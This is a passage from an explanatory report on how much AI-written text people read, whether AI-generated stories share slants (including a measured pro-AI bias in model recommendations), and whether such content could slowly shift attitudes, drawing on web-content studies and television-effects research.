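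The researchers could have missed a real relationship, so they also calculated how large an effect on attitudes they could rule out. For all but one of 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, though the conversion is inexact because the study measured changes on scales. Cultivation researchers found a gap of about that size between heavier and lighter television viewers, which they attribute to years of viewing. The study could therefore have missed an effect about that large, but its estimates were much smaller, at around 0.05 standard deviations. The result for voting rules out smaller effects because it averages over everyone, including the many people who saw almost nothing.

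The study also covered only one platform, and the researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. Because exposure wasn't random, they couldn't be confident that the relationships they estimated were causal.

The biggest problem with applying the study to slow drift is that it tested something different. It lasted months, whereas norms may take years to change. The agency's posts also competed with a presidential campaign, on subjects Americans were already arguing about. The attitude questions covered respondents' own positions and those of the candidates, but not what respondents thought other Americans approved of. If such posts change perceived norms before they change personal attitudes, these questions would have missed the change in norms.

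### AI-drafted petitions on Change.org

The petition site Change.org offers a closer test of AI text in ordinary use. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million petitions to compare changes in the first three countries with those in Australia over the same weeks. The researchers first checked that petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. Their method doesn't depend on guessing which petitions a model wrote. They estimated that the tool had generated more than half of the petitions written with access to it.

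Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49 percent) longer and made petitions 23 percent more similar to one another. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had dominated. Independent raters judged the petitions better written and more persuasive, yet they were no more likely to reach ten signatures or to receive a comment within 30 days. The likelihood of receiving a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. An influx of weaker writers doesn't seem to explain these results, because the number of people writing petitions hardly changed, and people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards did worse with the second.

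Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The tool may have improved the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes people care. Readers may have suspected AI and trusted the petition less. Or writers may have felt that the petition was hardly theirs and done less to share it. If the third explanation is right, the result is little evidence of how AI text affects readers.

Sceptics can fairly conclude that text raters find persuasive may not move anyone to act. But signatures don't measure attitudes, and a petition for hallway cameras could fail while still giving its readers the impression that tenants want the cameras. The petitions also became more alike, and cultivation requires, among other things, a consistent body of text, although similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar picture of the world.

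### Whether small effects accumulate or fade

AI text can change people's minds in experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several studies have found it at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. In one, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they interacted with an AI system, and by nine after they interacted with other people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an effect from text that people now see in everyday searches. Sceptics reply that people in experiments have to pay attention, and that researchers often measure the effect before it has had time to fade.

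Suppose a tenant reads one camera story a day, and each story shifts her acceptance by 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. If half of any shift fades within a week, the total levels off at about half a point, but if that takes a year, the total levels off at about 26 points. The 26-point figure is surely too high, because it assumes the thousandth story has as much effect as the first. To choose between such figures, researchers would need to measure how long the effect of a single story lasts.

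Fading is also less of an obstacle for everyday content than for a campaign. A campaign's effects can fade after it ends on election day, but everyday content keeps coming, so even a short-lived effect can persist for as long as the content does.

Sceptics have some evidence on repetition too. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, about three a day. It found only small effects on turnout. If each ad had a lasting effect, 754 of them should have changed turnout more. This is a serious problem for the idea that small effects simply add up, though people may resist political ads because they recognise them as attempts to influence them, and they have less reason to resist the parcel story.

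Neither pair of sceptics claims to have ruled out slow drift. Simon and Altay write that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtler ones. Kalla and Broockman allow that many contacts might together decide some elections, even if each has an effect too small to detect. They also note that American opinion on equality for gay and transgender people has changed, and suggest that sustained advocacy and the replacement of older generations can produce large changes. That example shows that attitudes can change greatly, but it involved open argument, which ambient content lacks.

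### When nobody is unexposed

A null result for one campaign may not hold for everything people read. An experiment measures only the difference between people who received a message and people who didn't. Suppose every tenant in a city has already read a thousand camera stories, and a researcher gives half of them ten more. If the two groups then answer alike, the researcher has learned about the effect of the extra ten stories but not about the effect of the first thousand.

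Gerbner pointed out that television had left no unexposed control group. The same could become true of AI text if search engines, email programs and magazines all use similar models.

That is a good reason to distrust comparisons between heavy and light readers, but the argument becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders reject every other kind of comparison too. If the stories have influenced everyone, attitudes should have moved since the stories became common, or moved sooner in countries that adopted the tools earlier. Defenders who commit to such a prediction in advance can be proved wrong. But no survey result could count against defenders who treat a gap between heavy and light readers as evidence of influence, the absence of a gap as evidence that the influence is universal, and unchanged attitudes as evidence that the stories are holding attitudes in place.

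## How much AI-written content people read

The sceptics' claim that scarce attention limits the influence of AI text depends on how much of it people read. Researchers can sample pages far more easily than they can observe reading, so most figures show how much AI text is published. These figures range from 10 percent to about half, partly because they measure different things.

### Counting published pages

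The most thorough of these counts is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, took the snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The paper estimates that 23.6 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

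Software that detects AI text makes mistakes in both directions, so Visokay and colleagues estimated its error rates instead of simply counting flagged pages. Pages archived before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so they treated flags on those pages as false alarms. To find out how much AI text the software misses, they ran it on collections of texts whose origin they knew. In its simplest form, the correction is

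true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages. It wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human-written pages and correctly flags 72 percent of AI-written ones, which is roughly how the study's main detector performed on English text. The true share of AI-written pages is then (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 23 percent. In the full model, the error rates also vary with the language and type of page.

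The researchers give a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which probably understates the uncertainty. When they assumed that the detectors' accuracy hadn't changed since 2021, the estimate rose to 27.7 percent, but that version fitted the data much worse. They also used a second detector on pages containing English, but it did little better than chance there, so the result depends heavily on the first.

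AI text is much more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when more well-linked sites link to it. Sites near the bottom include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. On the best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected.

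A site's PageRank is also the share of time that someone who followed links at random would spend there. Weighting pages by this score would lower the AI share from 23.6 percent to about 16 to 21 percent. The weighted share is a closer estimate of exposure, but real people don't just follow links at random. They also search, use apps and go back to sites they like.

### Why the estimates differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10 percent (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the share was 35 percent, the same as Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found for newly published websites. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the digital marketing agency Graphite estimates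 that 49.9 percent of new English articles were mainly AI-generated in early 2026.

| Source | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Detector errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Any language, old and new, at least 500 characters | Written or edited by AI | Corrected | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | Written or substantially edited by AI | Not corrected | 10% |
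| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's launch | Written or substantially edited by AI | Not corrected | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, at least 100 words | Mostly AI-written or AI-assisted | Not corrected | 49.9% |

The age of the pages can explain the gap between the two Pew figures. If 35 percent of newer pages contain AI text and hardly any older ones do, an overall share of 10 percent implies that about 29 percent of pages are newer. This estimate is rough because the Pew Research Center could date only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and those pages aren't a random sample.

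Graphite's figure is higher partly because it covers only articles and lists, which companies mass-produce to attract visitors from search engines. Its definition of AI writing is stricter than Pew's, though. Most of an article has to be AI-written or AI-assisted to count, so one that a model only touched up might count for Pew but not for Graphite. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* adds that people now use AI for outlining, drafting and editing, so many articles aren't clearly human-written or AI-written.

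Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8 percent of English-only pages, while Pew found it on 10 percent of English pages. This gap is harder to explain because both teams used the same archive and the same main detector. But Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, left out pages with little text, and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. They estimate that without these steps the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. Pew's 10 percent lies below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Pew may also have set the detector more strictly, since its detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in Visokay and colleagues' study.

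The trends differ too. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the growth of AI text across the web sped up. AI text's share of the whole web can keep rising after its share of new articles levels off, but that growth would gradually slow if nothing else changed. The acceleration must have another cause, perhaps AI text on non-article pages, such as small-business sites, or more AI editing of human writing.

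### What reaches readers

Search engines filter out some of this material. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14 percent of all the articles and 7 percent of those ranked first as AI-generated. Graphite's tests suggest that the detector wrongly flags about 4 percent of human-written articles. The correction above would reduce the two shares to about 10 and 3 percent.

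Results for Bing are less reassuring. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan et al., 2026) searched it for 10,000 how-to titles in 2025 and found that at least 13.6 percent of the sites it could classify were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 percent of the searches. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the rest, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The true share of machine-written sites is probably higher, because the study's detector misses text from newer models. It recognised none of the 67 sites that the researchers generated with an updated AI website builder in September 2026.

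He and Govindan also show that the number of pages is a poor measure of how much people read. They found 18 sites that shared one owner and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs. Someone looking up how long to boil an egg will read at most one of those posts.

Chatbots with web search also lead people to AI-written pages, but estimates of how often vary widely. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, classified as AI-generated 7.3 percent of the sources ChatGPT cited and 27.8 percent of those Microsoft's Copilot cited. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports 42.7 percent for ChatGPT in June 2026. The choice of prompts probably explains some of the gap, since the share in *RAG Collapse* was 27.5 percent for one type of prompt and 45.8 percent for the other.

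A chatbot's answer is AI-written even when people wrote its sources. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24 percent do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Chatbot answers may therefore be the main source of AI text for many people. However, an answer to a practical question, such as how to boil eggs, is unlikely to include background details like a hallway camera that could shift attitudes.

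Newspaper readers see less AI text, and they seldom know when they are reading it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 online articles that 1,500 newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9 percent were partly or fully AI-generated. Small local papers used AI more, so AI text's share of what people read is probably lower than its share of articles. Big papers also publish some AI text. Opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times more likely to contain it than news articles in the same papers.

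In music, too, the number of uploads is a poor guide to how much people listen. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of AI-generated tracks a day, but it has found that much of their streaming is fraudulent, so even play counts can overstate listening. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, and they might reach more people on a service that recommended them.

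Evidence is weakest for social media feeds, an obvious place for people to come across AI-written content. Visokay and colleagues left out most major social platforms because Common Crawl can't reach them, and AI detectors are unreliable on very short posts. Research cited by He and Govindan found that AI text grew sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit.

### Novels and short dramas

People buy AI-written fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged made up 20 percent of all titles, 12.1 percent of sales around launch, and 10 percent of the titles in the top 5 percent by sales.

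These books sold less well than others. The real gap is probably wider, because the sample excluded titles with almost no sales. But the 12.1 percent is an average over more than three years, and these books' share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Books with smaller amounts of AI text had another 19 percent that quarter, and books with no detected AI text had about 60 percent, down from nearly all sales in early 2023.

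These sales suggest that AI-written stories are already replacing some human-written ones, so people can read more AI text without spending more time reading. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so readers would have had difficulty avoiding it. But self-published genre fiction is only part of what people read, and buyers don't finish every book.

Customers don't often complain that a book seems AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction, and found that 4.4 percent of the reviews mentioned suspected AI authorship. The share was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI, whose readers may be better at recognising AI writing. The low overall share could mean that these bestsellers contain little AI text or that most readers don't notice it.

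Chinese short dramas, which people mostly watch on their phones, may reach a much larger audience. Producers released 430,000 of them between January and August 2026, and more than 90 percent were AI-made, according to figures from China's broadcasting regulator quoted in *生成式AI入侵，被喂食“泔水”的人开始抵抗* (洄野, 2026), an article about resistance to AI "slop". Many of the scripts are AI-written too. One scriptwriter went from five or six scripts a month to more than ten after her studio told its staff in March to use AI.

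Most AI dramas fail: only 0.47 percent pass 100 million plays, and fewer than 1.3 percent reach 50 million, which the industry treats as the break-even point. The hits could still add up to a lot of viewing, because so many dramas are released. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added 221,900 AI dramas in the first half of 2026. If 0.47 percent of those passed 100 million plays, about 1,040 hits had more than 100 billion plays between them. AI dramas and animated comics had about 600 million users in that period, so this would be roughly one play per user per day. The calculation is only illustrative, because the success rate may come from a different set of dramas and a play may last only seconds.

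Some AI fiction isn't counted because people generate it for themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds requests for fiction in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and notes that Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, had more than 20 million monthly users. These users choose the subject but may not choose background details, such as a camera in a story's hallway.

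### An illustration of one reader's week

The table shows how many AI-written items two imaginary readers might come across in a week. The item counts are invented. The AI shares for news, search and fiction are loosely based on the studies above, and those for social media are guesses.

| Type of item | Low: items read | Low: AI-written | High: items read | High: AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
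| News articles | 20 | 1 (5%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Pages found by searching | 10 | 1 (10%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Social media posts | 200 | 4 (2%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Chapters of genre fiction | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Chatbot answers | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 (100%) |
| **Total** | **230** | **6** | **825** | **119** |

The high total is about 20 times the low one. Social media posts make up more than half of each total, so their range is the widest, and the evidence on them is also the weakest.

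A tenant would have to read almost four camera stories a week to reach a thousand in five years. If one in 50 AI-written items showed a camera or tracker solving a problem, the first reader would see about 30 such items in five years and the second about 620. Most of them would be posts or chatbot answers, and only about 20 of the second reader's 620 would be chapters of fiction.

Both readers would also come across cameras in human writing. If one in 50 human-written items shows a camera in this way, and one in 25 AI-written items does, the first reader would see about 3 percent more of these cameras than if people had written everything, and the second reader about 14 percent more.

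Averages also hide people with unusual habits. Someone who reads little except self-published thrillers, or watches AI dramas for hours every evening, could get most of their stories from a model. Such people may be few, but researchers could survey them and compare them with people who read or watch as much fiction made by humans.

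## Whether AI-written stories lean in one direction

AI-written stories could shift attitudes to cameras only if they mostly portrayed cameras in the same way. Suppose a tenant reads a thousand stories with a hallway camera in them, and the camera is equally likely to do good or harm in each. By chance, she will read about 25 more stories of one kind than the other, but her neighbour may read more of the opposite kind, and across a city these differences cancel out. If the camera instead does good in 55 percent of the stories, readers will see on average 100 more stories where it does good than where it does harm, and these differences won't cancel out because they are in the same direction.

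Stories can also be very similar without leaning either way on the relevant question. A thousand stories about village festivals, for example, might express no view on cameras because none of them mentions one.

### Repeated plots

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka and collected 100 continuations. In Kafka's story, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in others he walked with the man to show him the way. Sixteen continuations mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

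Any one of these endings is unremarkable, but someone who read all of them would read about many helpful policemen. Xu and colleagues weren't studying attitudes to the police, but a default like this could contribute to slow drift if it recurred across many different stories.

To measure repetition more generally, the researchers cut stories off at successive points, had a model write 20 new continuations from each point, and counted how often the original plot elements came back. Elements of human stories rarely came back, but elements of AI-written stories often did, even when GPT-4 continued a story by LLaMA-3, a model from a different company. This shows that the models could predict each other's plots better than human ones. Because no people wrote alternative continuations, the study didn't measure how much human writers repeat one another. Both models are also now old.

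Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found a repeated plot that leans more clearly in one direction. In January 2025 they asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The prompt specified only a length and a nationality. In the typical story, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and organises a community event that revives the place. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories had the title "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers point out that the hero of Norway's best-known folktales does nearly the opposite, leaving home to seek his fortune and never thinking of going back.

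These stories favour tradition over change, so there is little reason to expect them to make readers fonder of new technology. In one set in Ghana, young people have forgotten the old customs because they are absorbed in their smartphones. But the finding concerns one model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt made the stories similar. A request for a "Norwegian story" may well produce folklore where a request for a story about neighbours would not.

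They also had no matched human stories for comparison, and some commercial fiction follows much the same formula. They cite a newspaper analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American producer of sentimental television films, which found that in 40 percent the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up. If AI stories replaced films like these, audiences would see little change.

### What newer models have in common

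In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human writers. They took 10,272 published short stories by people, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini then answered 304 questions about each of the 61,608 human and AI stories, without being told who wrote it. The table shows some of the largest differences.

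| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

These differences held across all five models, which is good evidence that models lean the same way in how they build stories. But the table makes the overall contrast look larger than it is, because Russell and colleagues chose the features that best separated AI from human writing.

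The parcel story doesn't fit the pattern very well, because a recording ends the quarrel, whereas protagonists in AI-written stories more often resolve conflicts through their own choices. A model might have the tenant knock on the student's door and apologise before anyone thinks of the camera. But a story in which a tenant objects to the camera and gradually learns to accept it would fit the pattern very well. So the tendency towards tidy endings doesn't show whether AI-written stories lean for or against monitoring.

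Stories by different models seem to vary more in content than in manner. Russell and colleagues classified the settings of 88 percent of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, the highest share of any model. Gossip drove the plot in 64 percent of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44 to 55 percent for the other sources. Gossip is a way of keeping watch on neighbours, so two models could portray monitoring differently even if neither mentioned a camera.

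In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a list of 200 possible requirements for a story and asked them to choose 20. The models chose requirements about style 1.78 times as often as those about events. Their preferences for content varied more between models. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose requirements about setting 71 percent more often than GPT-4.1 did, although GPT-4.1 was unusual and the other models were closer together. When the researchers asked for creativity, the models chose more requirements about setting and fewer about characters and events. Choosing from a list isn't the same as writing, but the results suggest that models' stories could share a tone while differing in content such as setting.

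Some of the shared tone may come from post-training, when developers adjust a model that has already learned to predict text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) gives the example of an eerie story about a painter. Neutral narration made up 32 percent of a human continuation, 50 percent of one by a model before post-training, and 68 percent of one by a post-trained model. If that is typical, characters in AI stories may react less to everything, including cameras. Developers could presumably change this by training models differently.

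Users' requests also influence which way the stories lean. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved fiction, and that users often asked for fan fiction and erotica. One user asked more than 30 times for versions of a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington. Such detailed requests leave a model fewer choices, so an audit based on short prompts may overstate how much these users' stories have in common.

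### Similarity and cheerfulness across the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for changes in web pages of all kinds. They took 33 monthly samples of newly archived English pages between August 2022 and May 2025, and used a detector to estimate how much of each sample was AI-written or AI-assisted. They tested six common beliefs about how AI text is changing the web by checking whether a measure of each change rose or fell with the AI share.

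| Expected change | Measure | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | Average similarity of pairs of pages, after a model converts their text into numbers | 0.47 |
| Factual errors increase | Share of sampled claims that human checkers refuted | −0.19 |
| Tone becomes more positive | Share of pages that an automated classifier labelled positive | 0.56 |
| Pages link less to other sites | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
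| Text becomes more padded | How much a compression program can shrink it | −0.02 |
| Writing styles become more alike | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 |

Only the correlations for meaning and positive tone were statistically significant. The other measures may also have changed, because with 33 months of data a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The result for style is also hard to interpret because the paper describes that measure in two different ways.

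Even the significant correlations are weak evidence that AI text caused the changes. The AI share rose over the period, so anything else that rose steadily would correlate with it. If the Internet Archive, which supplied the pages, had gradually collected more advertising, the samples could have become more cheerful and more alike regardless of who wrote them. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 33 months contain less information than 33 independent observations. A stricter test would be whether tone jumped in the same months as the AI share.

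Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were, but the scores were only 0.07 and 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical, so most pairs of pages in either group had little in common. The gap in tone was much larger, with average positive-sentiment scores of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. If AI caused that whole gap and wrote 35 percent of pages, the average score across all pages would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. But if people mostly use AI for advertisements they would have written just as positively themselves, the average might not rise at all.

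Stories with the same positive tone can also take opposite positions on cameras. The parcel story ends happily, but so would one in which the tenants persuade their landlord to take the camera down. A sentiment classifier could give both the same score. Readers may not object to the cheerfulness. In an experiment with ten pairs of stories, *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) found that people judged GPT-4o's stories kitschier than prize-winning human ones on the same themes, even when they preferred GPT-4o's.

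### How models rate AI

The clearest evidence that models lean in the same direction is their tendency to recommend AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including several from mid-2026, by asking for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or business ideas. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75 percent of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of fields of study and business ideas, but in only 41 percent of the investment lists.

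These lists don't establish a bias, because AI may be a good field to study. The prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" options at present, which makes models more likely to recommend AI. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a known answer. They had models estimate salaries from American labour records, and matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs in the same occupation, industry and state. The models overestimated salaries by 11 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for non-AI jobs.

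The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 of the matched pairs and left every other detail unchanged, so any change in the predicted salary came from the title. An AI-related title raised the prediction by about 10 percent, while the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more. The two titles often differed in other ways too, so the test can't isolate the effect of the word "AI".

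A third test compared AI degree programmes with those in related subjects such as computer science, so that general enthusiasm for technology should matter less. Models still overestimated the number of AI graduates by 28 percent relative to the others. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree tests, so switching models wouldn't remove the bias.

Someone who asks many such questions might well come to see AI as the obvious career. But that belief is about money and opportunity, and she could hold it while objecting to an AI system that watches her hallway. A model's advice also doesn't show how it will write fiction. It could recommend a degree in AI in one conversation and, in the next, write a story in which smartphones cause a village's decline.

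### An audit of monitoring in stories

There seems to be no published audit of how AI-written fiction portrays cameras, tracking, data sharing or AI characters. The nearest work on artificial characters includes a 2024 study by Nina Beguš that compared human and AI stories based on the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) covers that study. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects animal fables about AI and people that models wrote, some in their default persona and others as versions of Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. The default fables would be useful for an audit, although a model asked for a fable about AI may portray it differently from one that puts an AI character into an ordinary story.

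An audit would adapt Gerbner's message system analysis to compare AI-written stories with human ones. Russell and colleagues' design is a good starting point, but their prompts came from the human stories and could include important objects and events. If a camera mattered to the human plot, the prompt might mention it and all five models would then include one, which would hide any difference. A better design would give human writers and models the same premise with no device in it, such as a quarrel between neighbours over a lost parcel. The human stories would also have to be recent, whereas Russell and colleagues' collection includes work by Poe and Dickens, who wrote before hallway cameras existed.

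Coders would then answer a few questions about each story without knowing who wrote it.

| Question | Possible answers | The parcel story |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone monitor anyone? | Camera, location tracking, reading messages, data sharing, none | Camera |
| Who controls the monitoring? | Family, landlord, employer, company, government | Landlord |
| Who benefits? | The people watched, the watcher, both, nobody | The people watched |
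| Does anyone object? | Yes, no | No |
| Do events prove the objector right? | Yes, no, unclear | Not applicable |

For AI characters, the questions could cover whether they help or harm people, whether they obey them, and whether anyone distrusts them.

The coders should record what a story is about separately from what happens in it, as in the coding scheme from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). For example, two stories about distrust between neighbours may differ in whether a recording or a conversation ends the quarrel.

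Careful coders could disagree even about the parcel story, because the student benefits from the recording but the courier was on it too and may have lost his job. At least two people should code each story in a test sample, and the auditors should correct their agreement for chance, as Gerbner's team did. If two coders each marked an objection in a random tenth of stories, they would agree 82 percent of the time. Actual agreement of 90 percent would then give a corrected score of only (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

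For comparison, two people who checked a sample of Russell and colleagues' stories reached an agreement of 0.74. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reported 0.56 in *CASPER in the Machine* when experts judged questions such as whether a protagonist was complex or symbolic. Coders should find it easier to agree on whether a camera appears, but they may find it just as hard to agree on who benefits. Once people agree well enough, a model could code the remaining stories, as long as the auditors keep checking it against human coders.

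The audit would need many stories because most contain no monitoring. Suppose a camera or tracker solves a problem in one in 50 human stories and one in 25 AI stories. The auditors would need more than 1,100 stories from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Testing whether characters in AI stories object to monitoring less often would take even more. If someone objects in half of the human stories that contain monitoring and in 30 percent of the AI ones, the auditors would need about 90 such stories from each group. If one in 50 human stories contains monitoring, they would have to read about 4,500 to find 90. The auditors should also report each model separately, because models that lean in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

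Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Russell and colleagues spent only about $1,600 to have a model answer their 304 questions for the whole collection. They also released their 51,336 AI-written stories, so anyone could start counting the cameras in them. They couldn't release the human stories because of copyright, and paying writers for a new set would probably cost far more than coding the stories.

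## Whether stories that argue nothing can change norms

Even if an audit showed that AI-written stories favour hallway cameras, the stories might not influence readers. The best evidence on whether they would comes from television, because its signal reached some towns many years before others.

### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was even illegal to advertise contraceptives. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) asked whether evening soap operas, called novelas in Brazil, had contributed to the fall.

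"Soap Operas and Fertility: Evidence from Brazil" examines the main female character in 115 novelas that the network Globo broadcast in its two most popular slots between 1965 and 1999. Among characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. The novelas didn't discuss family planning, so they showed small families without arguing for them. The families were small partly because a novela usually follows four or five of them, and a plot with six children in each would be unmanageable. But several writers, who were in trouble with the military government, used their plots to criticise traditional values and machismo. Viewers therefore saw small families alongside open sympathy for a more modern way of life, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

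Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in each area before and after the signal arrived, and subtracted the nationwide decline. Because Globo reached the more developed areas first, they also controlled for wealth and education. Governments had handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which probably had little to do with local birth rates.

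The researchers took a 5 percent sample of the 1991 census and used the ages of the children living with each woman to work out when she had given birth. In the published version, a woman within range of Globo's signal was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a drop of 5 percent from the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling was associated with a drop of about the same size. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), Globo's arrival accounts for about 7 percent of the overall decline in fertility. The estimate covers everyone within range, including households without a television, so the effect on regular viewers was probably larger.

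Births in an area began to fall only when Globo arrived. They fell at once and then stayed lower by a similar amount, which looks more like a single drop than slow drift. Other estimates in the draft suggest that the effect accumulated, since each additional year of exposure lowered a woman's chance of giving birth a little further. The study is therefore clearer evidence that stories had an effect than that the effect was gradual.

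The researchers also tested whether people were responding to novelas or just to television. In a random tenth of the census areas, they compared the names of children born around 1994 with those of the main novela characters that year. At least one character's name was among the 20 most popular in 33 percent of the areas with Globo, but in only 8.5 percent of those without it. The second figure comes from a small sample, four of 47 areas. Novela names tend to be unusual, so coincidence is unlikely. The test shows that parents paid attention to novelas, although naming a child is a much smaller decision than choosing not to have another.

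A second network, SBT, relied heavily on imports, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no significant effect on births. If television had reduced births just by occupying people's evenings, SBT should have reduced them too. But SBT had a much smaller audience than Globo, so researchers could have missed a modest effect.

The census didn't record attitudes. Women who watched novelas may have come to want fewer children, or had always wanted fewer and now thought a small family would look normal.

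### Cable television in Indian villages and the trouble with comparisons

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied attitudes with a three-year survey of the same people in 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television during that time. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. Girls' school enrolment rose, and births fell, mainly because women spaced them further apart. They describe some of the effects as equivalent to about five years of education, and found that rural attitudes moved much closer to urban ones.

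These are large changes for so short a period, and the data come from 21 villages. The researchers didn't analyse which programmes people watched, so the villagers may have learned from news and advertisements as well as drama. Some women may have learned from television that educated people disapprove of wife-beating, and told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. That would still be a change in the norm they perceived, but not in their own attitudes.

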